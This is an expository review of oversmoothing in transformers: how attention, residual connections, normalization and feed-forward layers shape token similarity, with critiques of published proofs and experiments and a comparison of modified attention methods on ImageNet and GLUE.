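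The bound is cubic because the attention weights depend on the tokens. When tokens are nearly alike, their rows of attention weights differ by an amount proportional to $r^2$. Each token then receives almost the same average, and the remaining discrepancy is $r^2$ times the differences being averaged, which are of size $r$. This reasoning works only when the tokens are already close to identical. For $c = 1$ and $r = 2$, the bound is 8, so it doesn't guarantee any shrinkage. The gaps that Wang and colleagues found in the proof also concern whether it applies to larger differences.

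Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, using 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the residual connections, the token vectors rapidly collapsed in all three models. Keeping the feed-forward networks didn't seem to help, but Dong and colleagues caution against reading much into that result because those networks were receiving inputs unlike any from training.

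Dong and colleagues explain how residual connections protect against collapse by expanding the network into paths. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the heads or skips the layer, and its length is the number of heads it goes through. With 12 layers of 12 heads there are $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion, of which only 144 have length one. If long paths collapse, the few short ones have to preserve the differences between tokens. In three small trained models, they tested random samples of paths of a given length with the other paths removed. Paths of length one reached accuracies above 0.8 on memorizing labels, 0.6 on sorting letters and 0.65 on finding the outer points of a set, while long paths did little better than guessing.

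The paper's theorem about residual connections is much weaker than this explanation. The paper proves that infinitely many choices of weights keep the differences between tokens from shrinking, but its simplest example sets all value weights to zero, so attention adds nothing. It leaves a tight lower bound as an open problem.

### The argument that other parts only slow the loss

Wang and colleagues extended their bound on a single attention head to the rest of the layer. If multi-head attention multiplies the size of the non-constant component by at most $s$, adding a residual connection changes the bound to $1+s$. Adding a feed-forward network after that changes it to $\sigma_3(1+s)$, where $\sigma_3$ is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the feed-forward network has its own residual connection, the bound is $(1+\sigma_3)(1+s)$.

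They conclude that these parts amplify the constant and non-constant components by the same factor, and that "it is inevitable that high-frequency components are continuously diluted". The bounds don't support this, because they are upper limits on the non-constant component alone and can't show that it shrinks relative to the constant one.

The claim about equal amplification is also wrong. The residual connection passes both the constant component and the variation through unchanged, but the attention output contains more of the constant component, because averaging preserves it and weakens the variation. Adding that output therefore favours the constant component. Subtracting it favours the variation, just as subtracting a blurred copy of a photograph sharpens the image.

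Wang and colleagues also removed parts of DeiT-S, a trained 12-layer image transformer. Without residual connections, the non-constant component of the hidden states shrank exponentially with depth. This supports the claim that attention alone acts as a low-pass filter, but it doesn't show that a complete transformer must smooth its hidden states.

### Eigenvalues with a residual connection

Dovonon and colleagues make the subtraction argument exact for a simplified layer that repeats with the same attention matrix $A$ and the same weights:

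$$X_\ell = X_{\ell-1} + A X_{\ell-1} W$$

Here $W$ is the product of the value weights and the linear map that follows them. Take a pattern $a$ along the tokens that attention only rescales, so that $Aa = \lambda a$, and a direction $v$ among the channels that the weights only rescale, so that $v^T W = \mu v^T$. If the hidden states are $X = av^T$, attention contributes $\lambda\mu X$ and the residual connection contributes $X$. The layer therefore multiplies this component by

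$$1 + \mu\lambda$$

The constant pattern has an attention eigenvalue of 1, so each layer multiplies it by $1+\mu$. Any other pattern, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, changes in size relative to the constant pattern by a factor of $|1+\mu\lambda| / |1+\mu|$ per layer.

Suppose each of four tokens gives weight 0.4 to itself and 0.2 to each of the others. The attention eigenvalues are then 1 for the constant pattern and 0.2 for all variation. The channel (3, 1, 3, 1) has an average of 2 and variation of ±1. Attention turns it into (2.2, 1.8, 2.2, 1.8). If the value eigenvalue $\mu$ is 0.5, the layer adds half of this to the original channel and produces (4.1, 1.9, 4.1, 1.9), with an average of 3 and variation of ±1.1. If $\mu$ is −0.5, the layer subtracts half and produces (1.9, 0.1, 1.9, 0.1), with an average of 1 and variation of ±0.9. The ratio of variation to average therefore falls from 0.5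 to 0.37 when $\mu$ is 0.5 and rises to 0.9 when $\mu$ is −0.5.

With the same attention matrix, other value eigenvalues give the following factors:

| Value eigenvalue | Constant component, per layer | Variation, per layer | Relative variation, per layer | Relative variation, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.47 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
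| −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 2.8 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1,157 |
| −2 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.002 |

With a value eigenvalue of 0.5, the variation roughly triples over 12 layers, but the constant component grows 130-fold, so the relative variation falls to about 2% of its initial value. At −0.5, both components shrink, but the constant component shrinks faster, so the variation dominates. Without a residual connection, the value eigenvalue would cancel out of the ratio, and every row of the table would have a relative factor of 0.2.

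The last row shows that a strongly negative value eigenvalue smooths again. The subtraction overshoots, reversing the sign of the constant component but leaving its size unchanged. For an attention eigenvalue of 0.2, sharpening changes to smoothing when the value eigenvalue falls below −1.67.

A real value matrix has hundreds of eigenvalues. As depth grows without limit, the combination of attention and value eigenvalues with the largest factor $|1+\mu\lambda|$ dominates. Dovonon and colleagues derive a rule from this. If all value eigenvalues are positive, a constant pattern dominates and the tokens converge to one vector. If they all lie in $[-1, 0)$, a varying pattern dominates, and neither the vectors nor the angles converge.

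Sharpening is harder to guarantee than smoothing. With value eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5 in equal numbers and the attention matrix above, the largest factor is 1.5, which belongs to a constant pattern, so the network as a whole smooths even though half of its channel directions sharpen. Sharpening also doesn't prevent rank collapse. When a single varying pattern has the largest factor, every token becomes a positive or negative multiple of the same vector. The rank can stay higher only if several combinations of eigenvalues tie for the largest factor, which is why Dovonon and colleagues call rank collapse likely but not required.

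They wrongly state in their proof that a matrix of positive weights has only real eigenvalues. For example, if each of three tokens in a ring gives weight 0.8 to the next token, 0.1 to the remaining one and 0.1 to itself, two of the eigenvalues are complex. The rule about signs still holds, because every eigenvalue other than the constant pattern's is below 1 in absolute value. This is enough for the constant pattern to outweigh the others when all value eigenvalues are positive and to be outweighed when they are all between −1 and 0.

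The theorem assumes that every attention weight is positive, which isn't true with a causal mask. The same calculation still works if the attention matrix has a full set of eigenvectors. With a causal mask, the eigenvalues of this matrix are each token's attention weight on itself, which is 1 for the first token and less than 1 for the rest.

### Measurements on trained models

Dovonon and colleagues tracked the three measures through the layers of trained models. In four image transformers trained on the ImageNet dataset of labelled photographs, all three moved toward oversmoothing with depth, although the effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. In ViT-Ti, a small model trained on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, all three moved away from it. In Crammed BERT, a language model trained on a single graphics card in a day, the measures fluctuated between more and less smoothing.

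They also measured how much each type of layer changes the three quantities. These are their figures for attention in the unmodified models:

| Model | Training data | Non-constant / constant | Effective rank | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | CIFAR-100 | −0.165 | −0.171 | +0.040 |
| ViT-S | ImageNet | −0.123 | −15.454 | +0.129 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | −0.535 | −10.247 | +0.163 |
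| DeiT-B | ImageNet | −0.961 | −14.301 | +0.192 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | +0.008 | −18.671 | +0.072 |
| DeiT3-L | ImageNet | −1.012 | −16.939 | +0.211 |
| Crammed BERT | The Pile (text) | +0.994 | −5.927 | +0.263 |

By the first measure, attention smooths strongly in DeiT-B, has almost no effect in ViT-L and sharpens in Crammed BERT. This contradicts the claim that smoothing is inevitable. But by the other two measures, attention smooths in all seven models. Crammed BERT has the largest rises in both relative variation and cosine similarity. This could happen if attention turns the tokens toward a common direction while making their lengths more unequal. The result for that model therefore depends on whether differences in length count as variation.

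Feed-forward layers raised the ratio of non-constant to constant size in all seven models except DeiT3-L. In ViT-Ti they raised it by 0.425, while attention lowered it by 0.165, so the increase in variation with depth in that model doesn't come from attention.

The eigenvalue rule predicts these numbers poorly in ordinary trained networks. Dovonon and colleagues found that the value eigenvalues of trained image transformers lean toward the negative side, while those of language models spread evenly around zero. Attention in the image models mostly smooths, even though the signs of the eigenvalues suggest that these models, rather than the language models, should sharpen. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires all the eigenvalues to be negative.

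A more direct test is to train models with eigenvalues of a chosen sign. Dovonon and colleagues wrote the combined value matrix as $V\Lambda V^{-1}$, where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. They restricted those eigenvalues to between −1 and 0 for a "sharpening" model or between 0 and 1 for a "smoothing" one. They did not constrain the attention matrix, because it changes with every input.

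On CIFAR-100, the restriction had the predicted effect on all three measures. On ImageNet, it had little effect on the ratio or the cosine similarity and some effect on the effective rank in later layers. Attention even changed the ratio in the opposite direction to the one predicted, by −0.048 in the sharpening version of ViT-S and +0.043 in the smoothing version. On text, each version changed only some of the measures.

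Dovonon and colleagues suggest that normalization may be responsible. Layer normalization multiplies each channel by a learned weight, and training can make that weight negative. In most current models, normalization comes before attention, so a negative weight reverses the sign of what the value matrix receives. When they applied a single layer to an image 128 times, negative normalization weights turned smoothing into sharpening and sharpening into smoothing. The reversal did not occur when normalization came after the residual addition.

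### Single attention steps in language models

None of the models in that study generates text from left to right. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) studied four that do: LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B. Their analysis includes the residual connection, normalization and value weights. It covers one attention step at a time, so their result doesn't require unlimited depth or identical layers.

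Their theorem compares attention in which each token sees only itself, attention spread evenly over all earlier tokens, and every blend of the two. It gives one condition on the weights under which more mixing raises the average cosine similarity, and another under which it lowers it. For example, suppose the differences between tokens are equally large in every channel direction, the residual connection has strength 1, and the value matrix multiplies every vector by the same number $w$. More mixing then raises similarity when $w$ is positive and lowers it when $w$ is between −1 and 0, as in Dovonon and colleagues' rule.

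For a general matrix in the same setting, mixing is sure to lower similarity if the sum of the eigenvalues plus the sum of the squared entries is negative. The squared entries always count toward smoothing, so a matrix whose eigenvalues balance around zero fails this condition, and the theorem's formulas then give rising similarity. The language model that Dovonon and colleagues examined has such balanced eigenvalues, so one would expect few attention heads to sharpen.

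In tests on 50 sequences of web text, Súkeník and colleagues found that about half of the heads met the condition for smoothing and only a few met the condition for sharpening. In LLaMA3-8B, the value weights alone made tokens less alike, but attention more than offset this. When the researchers replaced the real attention weights with uniform ones, similarity rose much further. They rescaled each head's contribution to the size of the full hidden state, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of a head's effect than to its strength. They conclude that value weights and residual connections could counteract mixing but rarely do in trained language models. Smoothing is limited mostly because many heads hardly mix tokens.

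### Weights that change from layer to layer

The eigenvalue analysis applies to one layer repeated indefinitely. Real layers have different weights, and the signs of their eigenvalues alone don't determine the combined effect. For example, take a single channel with attention eigenvalues of 1 and 0.2, and let the value eigenvalue alternate between 0.5 and −0.5. The first layer multiplies the relative variation by 0.73 and the second multiplies it by 1.8, so each pair of layers sharpens the variation by a factor of 1.32.

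With many channels and random weights, the result is the opposite. Suppose attention is uniform and each layer has new random value weights, scaled so that the attention output is about as large as the average token vector. Attention then adds the same vector to every token, so the differences between tokens don't change. This vector is roughly perpendicular to the existing average, so the energy of the constant component doubles at each layer. After 12 layers, the relative variation has fallen by a factor of 64, even though the weights are equally likely to be positive or negative.

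This is close to the situation in an untrained transformer. Dovonon and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Noci and colleagues, which found that tokens collapse at initialization despite residual connections unless the network scales the attention branch down. In the example above, multiplying the output of each of $L$ layers by $1/\sqrt{L}$ limits the growth of the constant energy to $(1+1/L)^L$, which stays below 2.72 at any depth. Scaling layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ is not enough, because the constant energy then grows by a factor of $L+1$. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) likewise remarks that such scaling delays collapse without preventing it. Everett reports in *Transforming Rank* (2026) that many leading models don't scale the branch down at all.

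*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) finds that the strength of the residual connections and the size of the initial weights together determine whether tokens collapse or attention suffers the opposite problem, entropy collapse. In entropy collapse, each token's attention concentrates on very few other tokens.

*Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks* (2025) proves a related theorem for graph neural networks with random weights in each layer. The distribution of the weights affects the long-run rate of smoothing only if the network has residual connections. The same is true in the fixed-weight calculation, because the value eigenvalue cancels out of the ratio without a residual connection.

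### Normalization

Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalization plays no role in rank collapse, but their derivation treats it as rescaling each channel by a number that all tokens share. The next weight matrix can absorb that number. A transformer's layer normalization instead rescales each token by its own number, which the weights can't absorb.

Normalization can keep tokens apart. Suppose two tokens hold opposite vectors $v$ and $-v$, and each gives weight 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other. Attention without a residual connection shrinks them to $0.2v$ and $-0.2v$, and normalization restores their original lengths, so they never merge. If they start slightly less than opposite, however, they will drift together. According to *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, the 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues on masks and layer normalization shows more generally that attention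 with layer normalization can sustain stationary arrangements of any rank from one to full.

The placement of normalization also affects the speed of collapse. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, compared several placements in a model with residual connections, no feed-forward layers and value weights equal to the identity. All value eigenvalues are then 1, which favours smoothing. They started with tokens of equal length at right angles to one another and tracked their common cosine similarity. The gap between that similarity and 1 shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ at depth $t$ if normalization follows the residual addition, as in BERT, but only like $1/t^2$ if it comes before attention, as in most current language models.

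The slowdown occurs because nothing resets the length of the hidden state in the second arrangement. Each layer adds an update of about the same size to an ever longer vector, so later updates change its direction less. The tokens still converge in direction, but a network of realistic depth may end long before that happens. Everett finds a similar contrast in feed-forward blocks at initialization, where rank collapses under the first arrangement and levels off under the second. That result mainly concerns the rank of the gradients rather than similarity between tokens.

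### Feed-forward layers

Dong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both suggest that the feed-forward network may slow smoothing, but it can also cause collapse. Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026) prove in *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* that a suitable feed-forward layer can bring nearly any starting set of tokens arbitrarily close to one chosen vector, whatever the query, key and value weights are.

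In this model, hidden states have length 1 and depth is continuous. The feed-forward layer pushes every token toward the target with a force $k$. Attention can push back with a force of at most $\|V\|$, the most that the value matrix can stretch a vector. If $k$ is larger than $\|V\|$, every token keeps moving toward the target, except one that starts exactly opposite to it. If $k$ is smaller, there are value matrices for which no feed-forward layer can bring the tokens together at the target. In a simulation with such a matrix, 100 tokens failed to gather when $k$ was below $\|V\|$ but gathered at the target when it was above.

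The same construction can drive the tokens to several separate targets, so a feed-forward layer can create several clusters as well as one. The proof uses a specially designed activation function and doesn't show that trained layers behave this way. In deployed transformers, Maranzatto and colleagues found feed-forward layers that exceeded the threshold for some inputs, and later layers that stayed below it.

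Results from trained models suggest that clusters are the more realistic outcome. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) describes a 24-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text with constraints on the signs of the eigenvalues of its attention weight matrices. With normalization and feed-forward layers in place, the token vectors formed several persistent groups with similar directions in the later layers. The paper reports similar clustering in GPT-2 without the constraints.

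## Measurements and modified attention in trained models

The three measures of oversmoothing don't distinguish slow variation between tokens from fast variation. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) looked at the fastest variation separately in trained image models and found that attention mostly weakens it and feed-forward layers strengthen it. Several groups have since changed attention so that it lets more variation through, and their models usually become more accurate, though it is harder to show that the extra variation is the reason.

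### The fastest wave relative to the constant component

Image patches lie on a grid, so Park and Kim apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform to each channel. They follow the diagonal of the result from frequency 0, the constant component, to frequency π, a checkerboard that changes sign at every patch. Their measure is the difference in log amplitude between the two ends,

$$\Delta = \log|c_\pi| - \log|c_0|$$

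averaged over the channels and over a whole test set. A lower value means less of the fastest variation relative to the constant component.

The channel (3, 1, 3, 1) from the earlier examples has an amplitude of 2 in its fastest bin and 4 in bin 0, so Δ is ln(2/4), or −0.69. Halving the variation lowers Δ to −1.39. Adding 10 to every token of the original channel lowers Δ to −2.48, although the differences between tokens stay the same. Δ also ignores every frequency between bin 0 and the fastest bin. The channel (3, 3, 1, 1) varies just as much as the original but has an amplitude of 0 in the fastest bin, so its Δ is minus infinity.

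In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, attention blocks almost always lowered Δ and feed-forward blocks raised it, except in the early layers, where attention raised it too. Park and Kim found broadly the same pattern in PiT, which shrinks the grid of tokens in stages, and in Swin, which also limits attention to small windows. ResNet, a convolutional network, amplified high frequencies.

Park and Kim also measured the variance of each channel across the grid, which is its non-constant energy divided by the number of tokens. Adding a constant doesn't change this variance. Attention tended to lower it and feed-forward layers raised it, so a growing constant component can't fully explain attention's effect on Δ. The variance still tended to rise with depth, because the rest of the network added more than attention removed. Park and Kim point out that the proof by Wang and colleagues concerns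 the softmax matrix and doesn't guarantee that whole attention blocks act as low-pass filters, and the early layers show that they don't always do so.

### Noise at chosen frequencies

Park and Kim then added random noise to the input images, one narrow frequency band at a time, and measured how much accuracy fell. The transformer lost the most accuracy with low-frequency noise, and ResNet with high-frequency noise. Low frequencies in an image mainly correspond to shapes and high frequencies to textures, so they infer that attention is biased toward shape and convolution toward texture.

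The result shows that the transformer tolerates fine-grained noise better than ResNet. It is weaker evidence about attention, because the frequencies in this test are measured across pixels, not tokens. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, a common choice, the fastest wave across tokens has a period of 32 pixels, while the fastest wave in the image has a period of 2. That fastest image wave, such as vertical stripes one pixel wide, looks the same in every patch, so it gives every token the same initial vector, apart from position information, and becomes part of the constant component of the hidden states.

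The comparison is also between two whole networks, which differ in more than attention. Sensitivity to noise in a frequency band doesn't establish whether a network relies on shape or texture to name an object. A direct test would need images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, removed frequencies from test images. Their transformer, ViT-B, was more accurate than ResNet-50 on the original images (82.0% against 79.8%) and on images with only low frequencies, but less accurate on images with only high frequencies. They suggest that low-pass attention may be the cause. But training changed the result considerably. When ViT-B also learned from the outputs of a convolutional network, its accuracy rose to 83.6%, mainly because it used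 high frequencies better. Of three ways of altering the training images, RandAugment helped least on low frequencies and most on high ones. The softmax in attention was the same throughout, so it can't by itself determine how well a transformer uses high frequencies.

### Feed-forward layers under different training

A more recent measurement also separates the two kinds of block. In *Spec²R*, Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026) compared DINO, an image transformer trained without labels, with DeiT-III, which was trained to classify labelled images. They calculated the amplitude-weighted average of all spatial frequencies in the hidden states, using only the three directions in which the final layer's patch vectors vary most.

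In DINO, the average frequency fell through the first seven blocks and then stayed level or fell slightly, while in DeiT-III it rose with depth. Attention lowered the frequency or left it about the same in both models. The difference came from the feed-forward layers, which consistently raised the frequency in blocks 5 to 8 of DeiT-III. Wróbel and colleagues saw similar behaviour in other supervised models. The attention results agree with Park and Kim's, but in these results the feed-forward effect depends on how the model was trained.

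The added high frequencies in DeiT-III didn't help locate objects. Wróbel and colleagues froze the attention weights and fine-tuned the feed-forward layers and the classifier with a penalty on any rise in average frequency, plus terms to preserve the orientation of patterns and the model's original outputs. In the final layer, the share of the best head's attention that fell inside the labelled object boxes rose from 66% to 86%, compared with 79% for DINO, and classification accuracy remained competitive. A remedy for oversmoothing would instead raise the average frequency.

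Measurements that cover whole layers can't separate the effects of attention and feed-forward blocks. For example, *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) applies a measure like Park and Kim's to models that process images and text together. In one of three designs, the relative amplitude of high frequencies rose through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply in the last ones, but either or both kinds of block could have contributed to these changes.

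### AttnScale and FeatScale

Wang and colleagues proposed two changes to attention based on their theorem. AttnScale splits the attention matrix into uniform averaging and a remainder, and scales the remainder:

$$\hat{A} = \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T + (1+\omega)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T\right)$$

Each head in each layer has its own $\omega$, which starts at zero and changes during training. A 12-layer DeiT-S with six heads per layer therefore gains only 72 parameters.

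In the four-token matrix, each token has a weight of 5/8 on itself and 1/8 on each of the others. Subtracting the uniform average of 1/4 leaves a remainder of 3/8 and −1/8. If $\omega$ is 1, the remainder doubles to 3/4 and −1/4. Adding back 1/4 gives weights of 1 and 0, so each token keeps its own value. If $\omega$ is 3, the weights are 1.75 and −0.25, and attention doubles the variation between tokens. The rows still sum to one, but the low-pass theorem does not cover matrices with negative weights.

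However, the remainder isn't a pure high-pass filter, because it can also change the constant component. In the earlier two-token example, where token 1 receives more attention, attention turns (0, 4) into (0.4, 2.8) and lowers the average from 2 to 1.6. Setting AttnScale's $\omega$ to 1 gives (−1.2, 3.6), which doubles the variation from ±1.2 to ±2.4 but also lowers the average to 1.2.

FeatScale avoids this by splitting the output of attention instead of the matrix:

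$$\mathcal{DC}[\mathrm{MSA}(X)]\,(I + \mathrm{diag}(s)) + \mathcal{HC}[\mathrm{MSA}(X)]\,(I + \mathrm{diag}(t))$$

The vectors $s$ and $t$ each hold one learned number per channel, so the model can rescale the constant and non-constant components separately in each channel.

On ImageNet, AttnScale raised the accuracy of the 12-layer DeiT-S from 79.8% to 80.7%, and FeatScale raised it to 80.9%. Consistent with the theory, the learned $\omega$ values grew with depth, and $t$ was consistently larger than $s$, by a margin that also widened with depth. Token vectors in the deep layers were less similar to one another than in the unmodified model.

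The accuracy gains were smaller with 24 layers, from 80.5% to 81.1% and 81.3%, even though loss of variation should do more damage in a deeper network. The 80.5% baseline comes from Wang and colleagues' own run. They also list a previously reported figure of 81.0% for the same model, and against that baseline the gains would be 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Graph-filter attention

Choi, Wi and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!*, treat tokens as the nodes of a graph and attention weights as its links. Multiplying by the attention matrix is then the simplest filter on that graph. They add the identity matrix, which returns each token's own value, and a higher power of $A$:

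$$H = w_0 I + w_1 A + w_K A^K$$

The square of the attention matrix passes information along two links. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences, one comparing books with pencils and the other comparing books with computers, where "books" connects "pencils" to "computers". The filter's three coefficients can be negative, so it can subtract averages as well as add them.

Computing high powers takes a lot of computation, so the method replaces $A^K$ with $A + (K-1)(A^2 - A)$, a straight-line extrapolation from the first two powers. The approximation is poor. For an attention eigenvalue of 0.2 and $K = 5$, the true power is 0.0003, but the formula gives −0.44. The error bound, $2K\sqrt{N}$, is larger than the greatest possible size of the power itself, $\sqrt{N}$. But the method doesn't seem to need an accurate power. On the language benchmark GLUE, BERT averaged 83.39 with the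 exact power and 83.58 with the formula, compared with 82.51 for plain BERT.

The table gives the ImageNet accuracies for the three methods, in per cent:

| Model | Unmodified | AttnScale | FeatScale | Graph filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, 12 layers | 79.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| DeiT-S, 24 layers | 80.5 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| CaiT-S | 82.6 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Swin-S | 82.9–83.0 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 83.0 |

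In language models, the benefit depended heavily on the task. RoBERTa's GLUE average rose from 85.87 to 86.79. Its score on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, rose from 60.34 to 64.11 with 144 extra parameters. GPT-2 was the only left-to-right model in the comparison, and its average perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, barely changed, from 18.806 to 18.764. In speech recognition, the filter cut the word error rate of a transformer trained on 100 hours of speech from 11.02% to 10.30% on clean recordings.

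The GLUE figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Choi and colleagues report results for the best $K$ from 2 to 10 separately for each task. With a single $K$ for all tasks, BERT with the method averages between 83.1 and 83.5. This is still better than plain BERT, but no longer better than ContraNorm, another remedy for oversmoothing, which averages 83.48.

There is a more basic problem with $K$. Collecting the terms of the approximated filter gives

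$$H = w_0 I + \big(w_1 - (K-2)w_K\big)A + (K-1)w_K A^2$$

If training sets all three coefficients, every $K$ from 2 upward allows exactly the same filters. Yet the 12-layer DeiT-S scored 79.27% with $K = 2$, below the unmodified model, and 81.12% with $K = 3$. That gap is larger than the method's reported gain of 1.3 points. Under a different training recipe, $K = 2$, 3 and 4 gave nearly identical results with 12 layers, but with 16 layers $K = 2$ was 1.4 points ahead of the others. These differences can't come from the range of filters available. They must come from how $K$ affects the course of training, or from chance. (Choi and colleagues also allow $w_0$ and $w_1$ to be fixed in advance, in which case $K$ does change the available filters.)

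In 2025, Wi and colleagues developed a successor, Attentive Graph Filter, that never computes the attention matrix. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as $U\Sigma V^T$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. The new method generates all three factors directly from the hidden states, with a separate set of singular values for each token, and applies a learned polynomial to those values. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the sequence length instead of its square. The factors are only loosely a singular value decomposition, because a softmax makes every entry of $U$ and $V$ positive, and columns of positive numbers can't be perpendicular. A penalty during training only pushes the columns closer to perpendicular.

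The method raised average accuracy on ten time-series datasets from 71.9% to 75.1%, and on the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with long inputs, from 58.8% to 60.1%. On six of the time-series datasets, Wi and colleagues also tested versions without the polynomial filter, which generally did worse. With DeiT-S on ImageNet, the method greatly reduced oversmoothing, lowering the average cosine similarity between tokens in the deepest layers from nearly 0.9 to nearly 0.5. But accuracy rose only from 79.8% to 80.3%, a smaller gain than any of the three earlier methods achieved on the same model.

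### Why the modified models might be better

All these methods add learned parameters, which could help for reasons unrelated to frequency. Wang and colleagues compare their gains with those of LayerScale, which multiplies each channel of a block's output by a learned factor and so treats all frequencies alike. On the 12-layer DeiT-S, LayerScale gains 0.7 points, compared with 0.9 for AttnScale and 1.1 for FeatScale. LayerScale therefore achieves most of the improvement without separating the constant component from the rest. For 24-layer models, Choi and colleagues list LayerScale at 82.4%, higher than every method in the table, but that figure comes from another paper and the training recipe may differ.

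CaiT provides better evidence for the frequency explanation because it already contains LayerScale, and AttnScale and FeatScale each still added 0.6 points. In a further control, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained CaiT models for 60 epochs with and without the new parameters, which gave an advantage of 0.2 to 0.3 points. They don't report how much either result varies across random seeds. Their controls also don't include a version of FeatScale with $s$ and $t$ forced to be equal, which would have isolated the effect of treating the two components differently.

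Bai and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, though they changed the training images rather than attention. They trained ViT-B on images with small adversarial changes, chosen to make the model fail, and varied only the frequencies of those changes. Accuracy was 81.9% with low-frequency changes, about the same as the 82.0% baseline, and 83.0% with high-frequency changes, so the frequency band did matter here. As in the noise test, however, these are frequencies in the image, and better use of fine detail in the input doesn't necessarily mean that hidden states vary faster between tokens.

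*Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026) poses the most serious difficulty for the low-pass explanation. It replaces the attention matrix $A$ in some heads with $I - A$, which gives each token's difference from its weighted average. This is the graph filter with $w_0 = 1$, $w_1 = -1$ and no higher powers. The change adds no parameters, so extra learned scales can't explain its effect. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) also inverts attention to obtain a high-pass filter, for tasks that need an output at every point of an image.

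On ImageNet, replacing three of the twelve heads in each layer with heads that pass only differences between tokens raised accuracy from 81.45% to 82.73%, averaged over three random seeds, with standard deviations below 0.2 points. Replacing all twelve gave 82.32%. Cosine similarity between tokens rose more steeply with depth as more heads were replaced, although such heads might be expected to keep tokens distinct.

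The residual connection explains how this can happen. An ordinary head multiplies a pattern by $1 + \mu\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the attention eigenvalue and $\mu$ is the value eigenvalue. A Laplacian head multiplies it by $1 + \mu(1-\lambda)$ instead. The constant pattern has $\lambda = 1$, so a Laplacian head leaves it unchanged whatever the value weights are. If $\lambda = 0.2$ for all variation and $\mu = -0.5$, the Laplacian head shrinks the variation to 0.6 of its size, and (3, 1, 3, 1) becomes (2.6, 1.4, 2.6, 1.4). An ordinary head with the same values would sharpen the pattern. The network can therefore use a Laplacian head to remove differences between tokens while preserving what they have in common, and trained networks appear to do so.

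Zhang and Papyan found gains in left-to-right language models as well, at three sizes from 135 million to 1.45 billion parameters. In the largest, replacing every head lowered the validation loss from 0.6850 to 0.6790 bits per byte. Smoothing has a looser meaning in these models, because the tokens in a text have different continuations to predict and making them all alike wouldn't help. The token vectors varied along fewer directions, and those with the same next token formed more distinct groups.

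## Energy concentration in deeper layers and its possible causes

Most measurements so far come from image models and compare the highest-frequency component with the constant component. In text models, researchers have plotted the whole spectrum and found that the share of energy in the lowest frequency bins grows with depth. Attention is an obvious possible cause of this energy concentration because it averages over tokens. But a vector shared by all tokens, smooth position signals, a single token vector with a very large norm, the text itself, and the method used to compute the spectrum can all produce or distort the same pattern.

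### Spectra of text models

He et al. measured the frequency spectrum of RoBERTa-base's hidden states on the WikiText-103 validation set, which is drawn from Wikipedia articles. The word embeddings, which are the vectors the model starts from, have a nearly flat spectrum with several spikes at low frequencies. In deeper layers, the energy shifts toward low frequencies and the spikes smooth out, leaving a long tail at high frequencies. He et al. take this to mean that deeper hidden states are "more locally correlated".

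The expected spectrum is flat, with the same energy in every bin, if the tokens' values are independent of one another and average zero. This is roughly true at the embeddings, because consecutive words such as "the", "treaty" and "was" have little in common as vocabulary entries.

In *FreqKV*, Kai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same tilt toward low frequencies in LLaMA-2-7B, a left-to-right language model, on 1,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They applied the cosine transform to the model's keys (the vectors $XW_K$ that attention compares with each token's query) and values (the vectors $XW_V$ that it then averages). Energy is not strongly concentrated at low frequencies in the first layer, but it shifts steadily toward them in later layers. The spectra of individual attention heads differ in size but have similar shapes, so a few unusual heads can't account for the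 average.

Each attention layer normalizes the hidden states, then applies linear maps to produce keys and values. A linear map only recombines channels, so it can't create a frequency that its input lacks, but it can change the relative strengths of the frequencies. If the slow variation lies in channels to which $W_K$ gives little weight, the keys will vary faster than the hidden states do.

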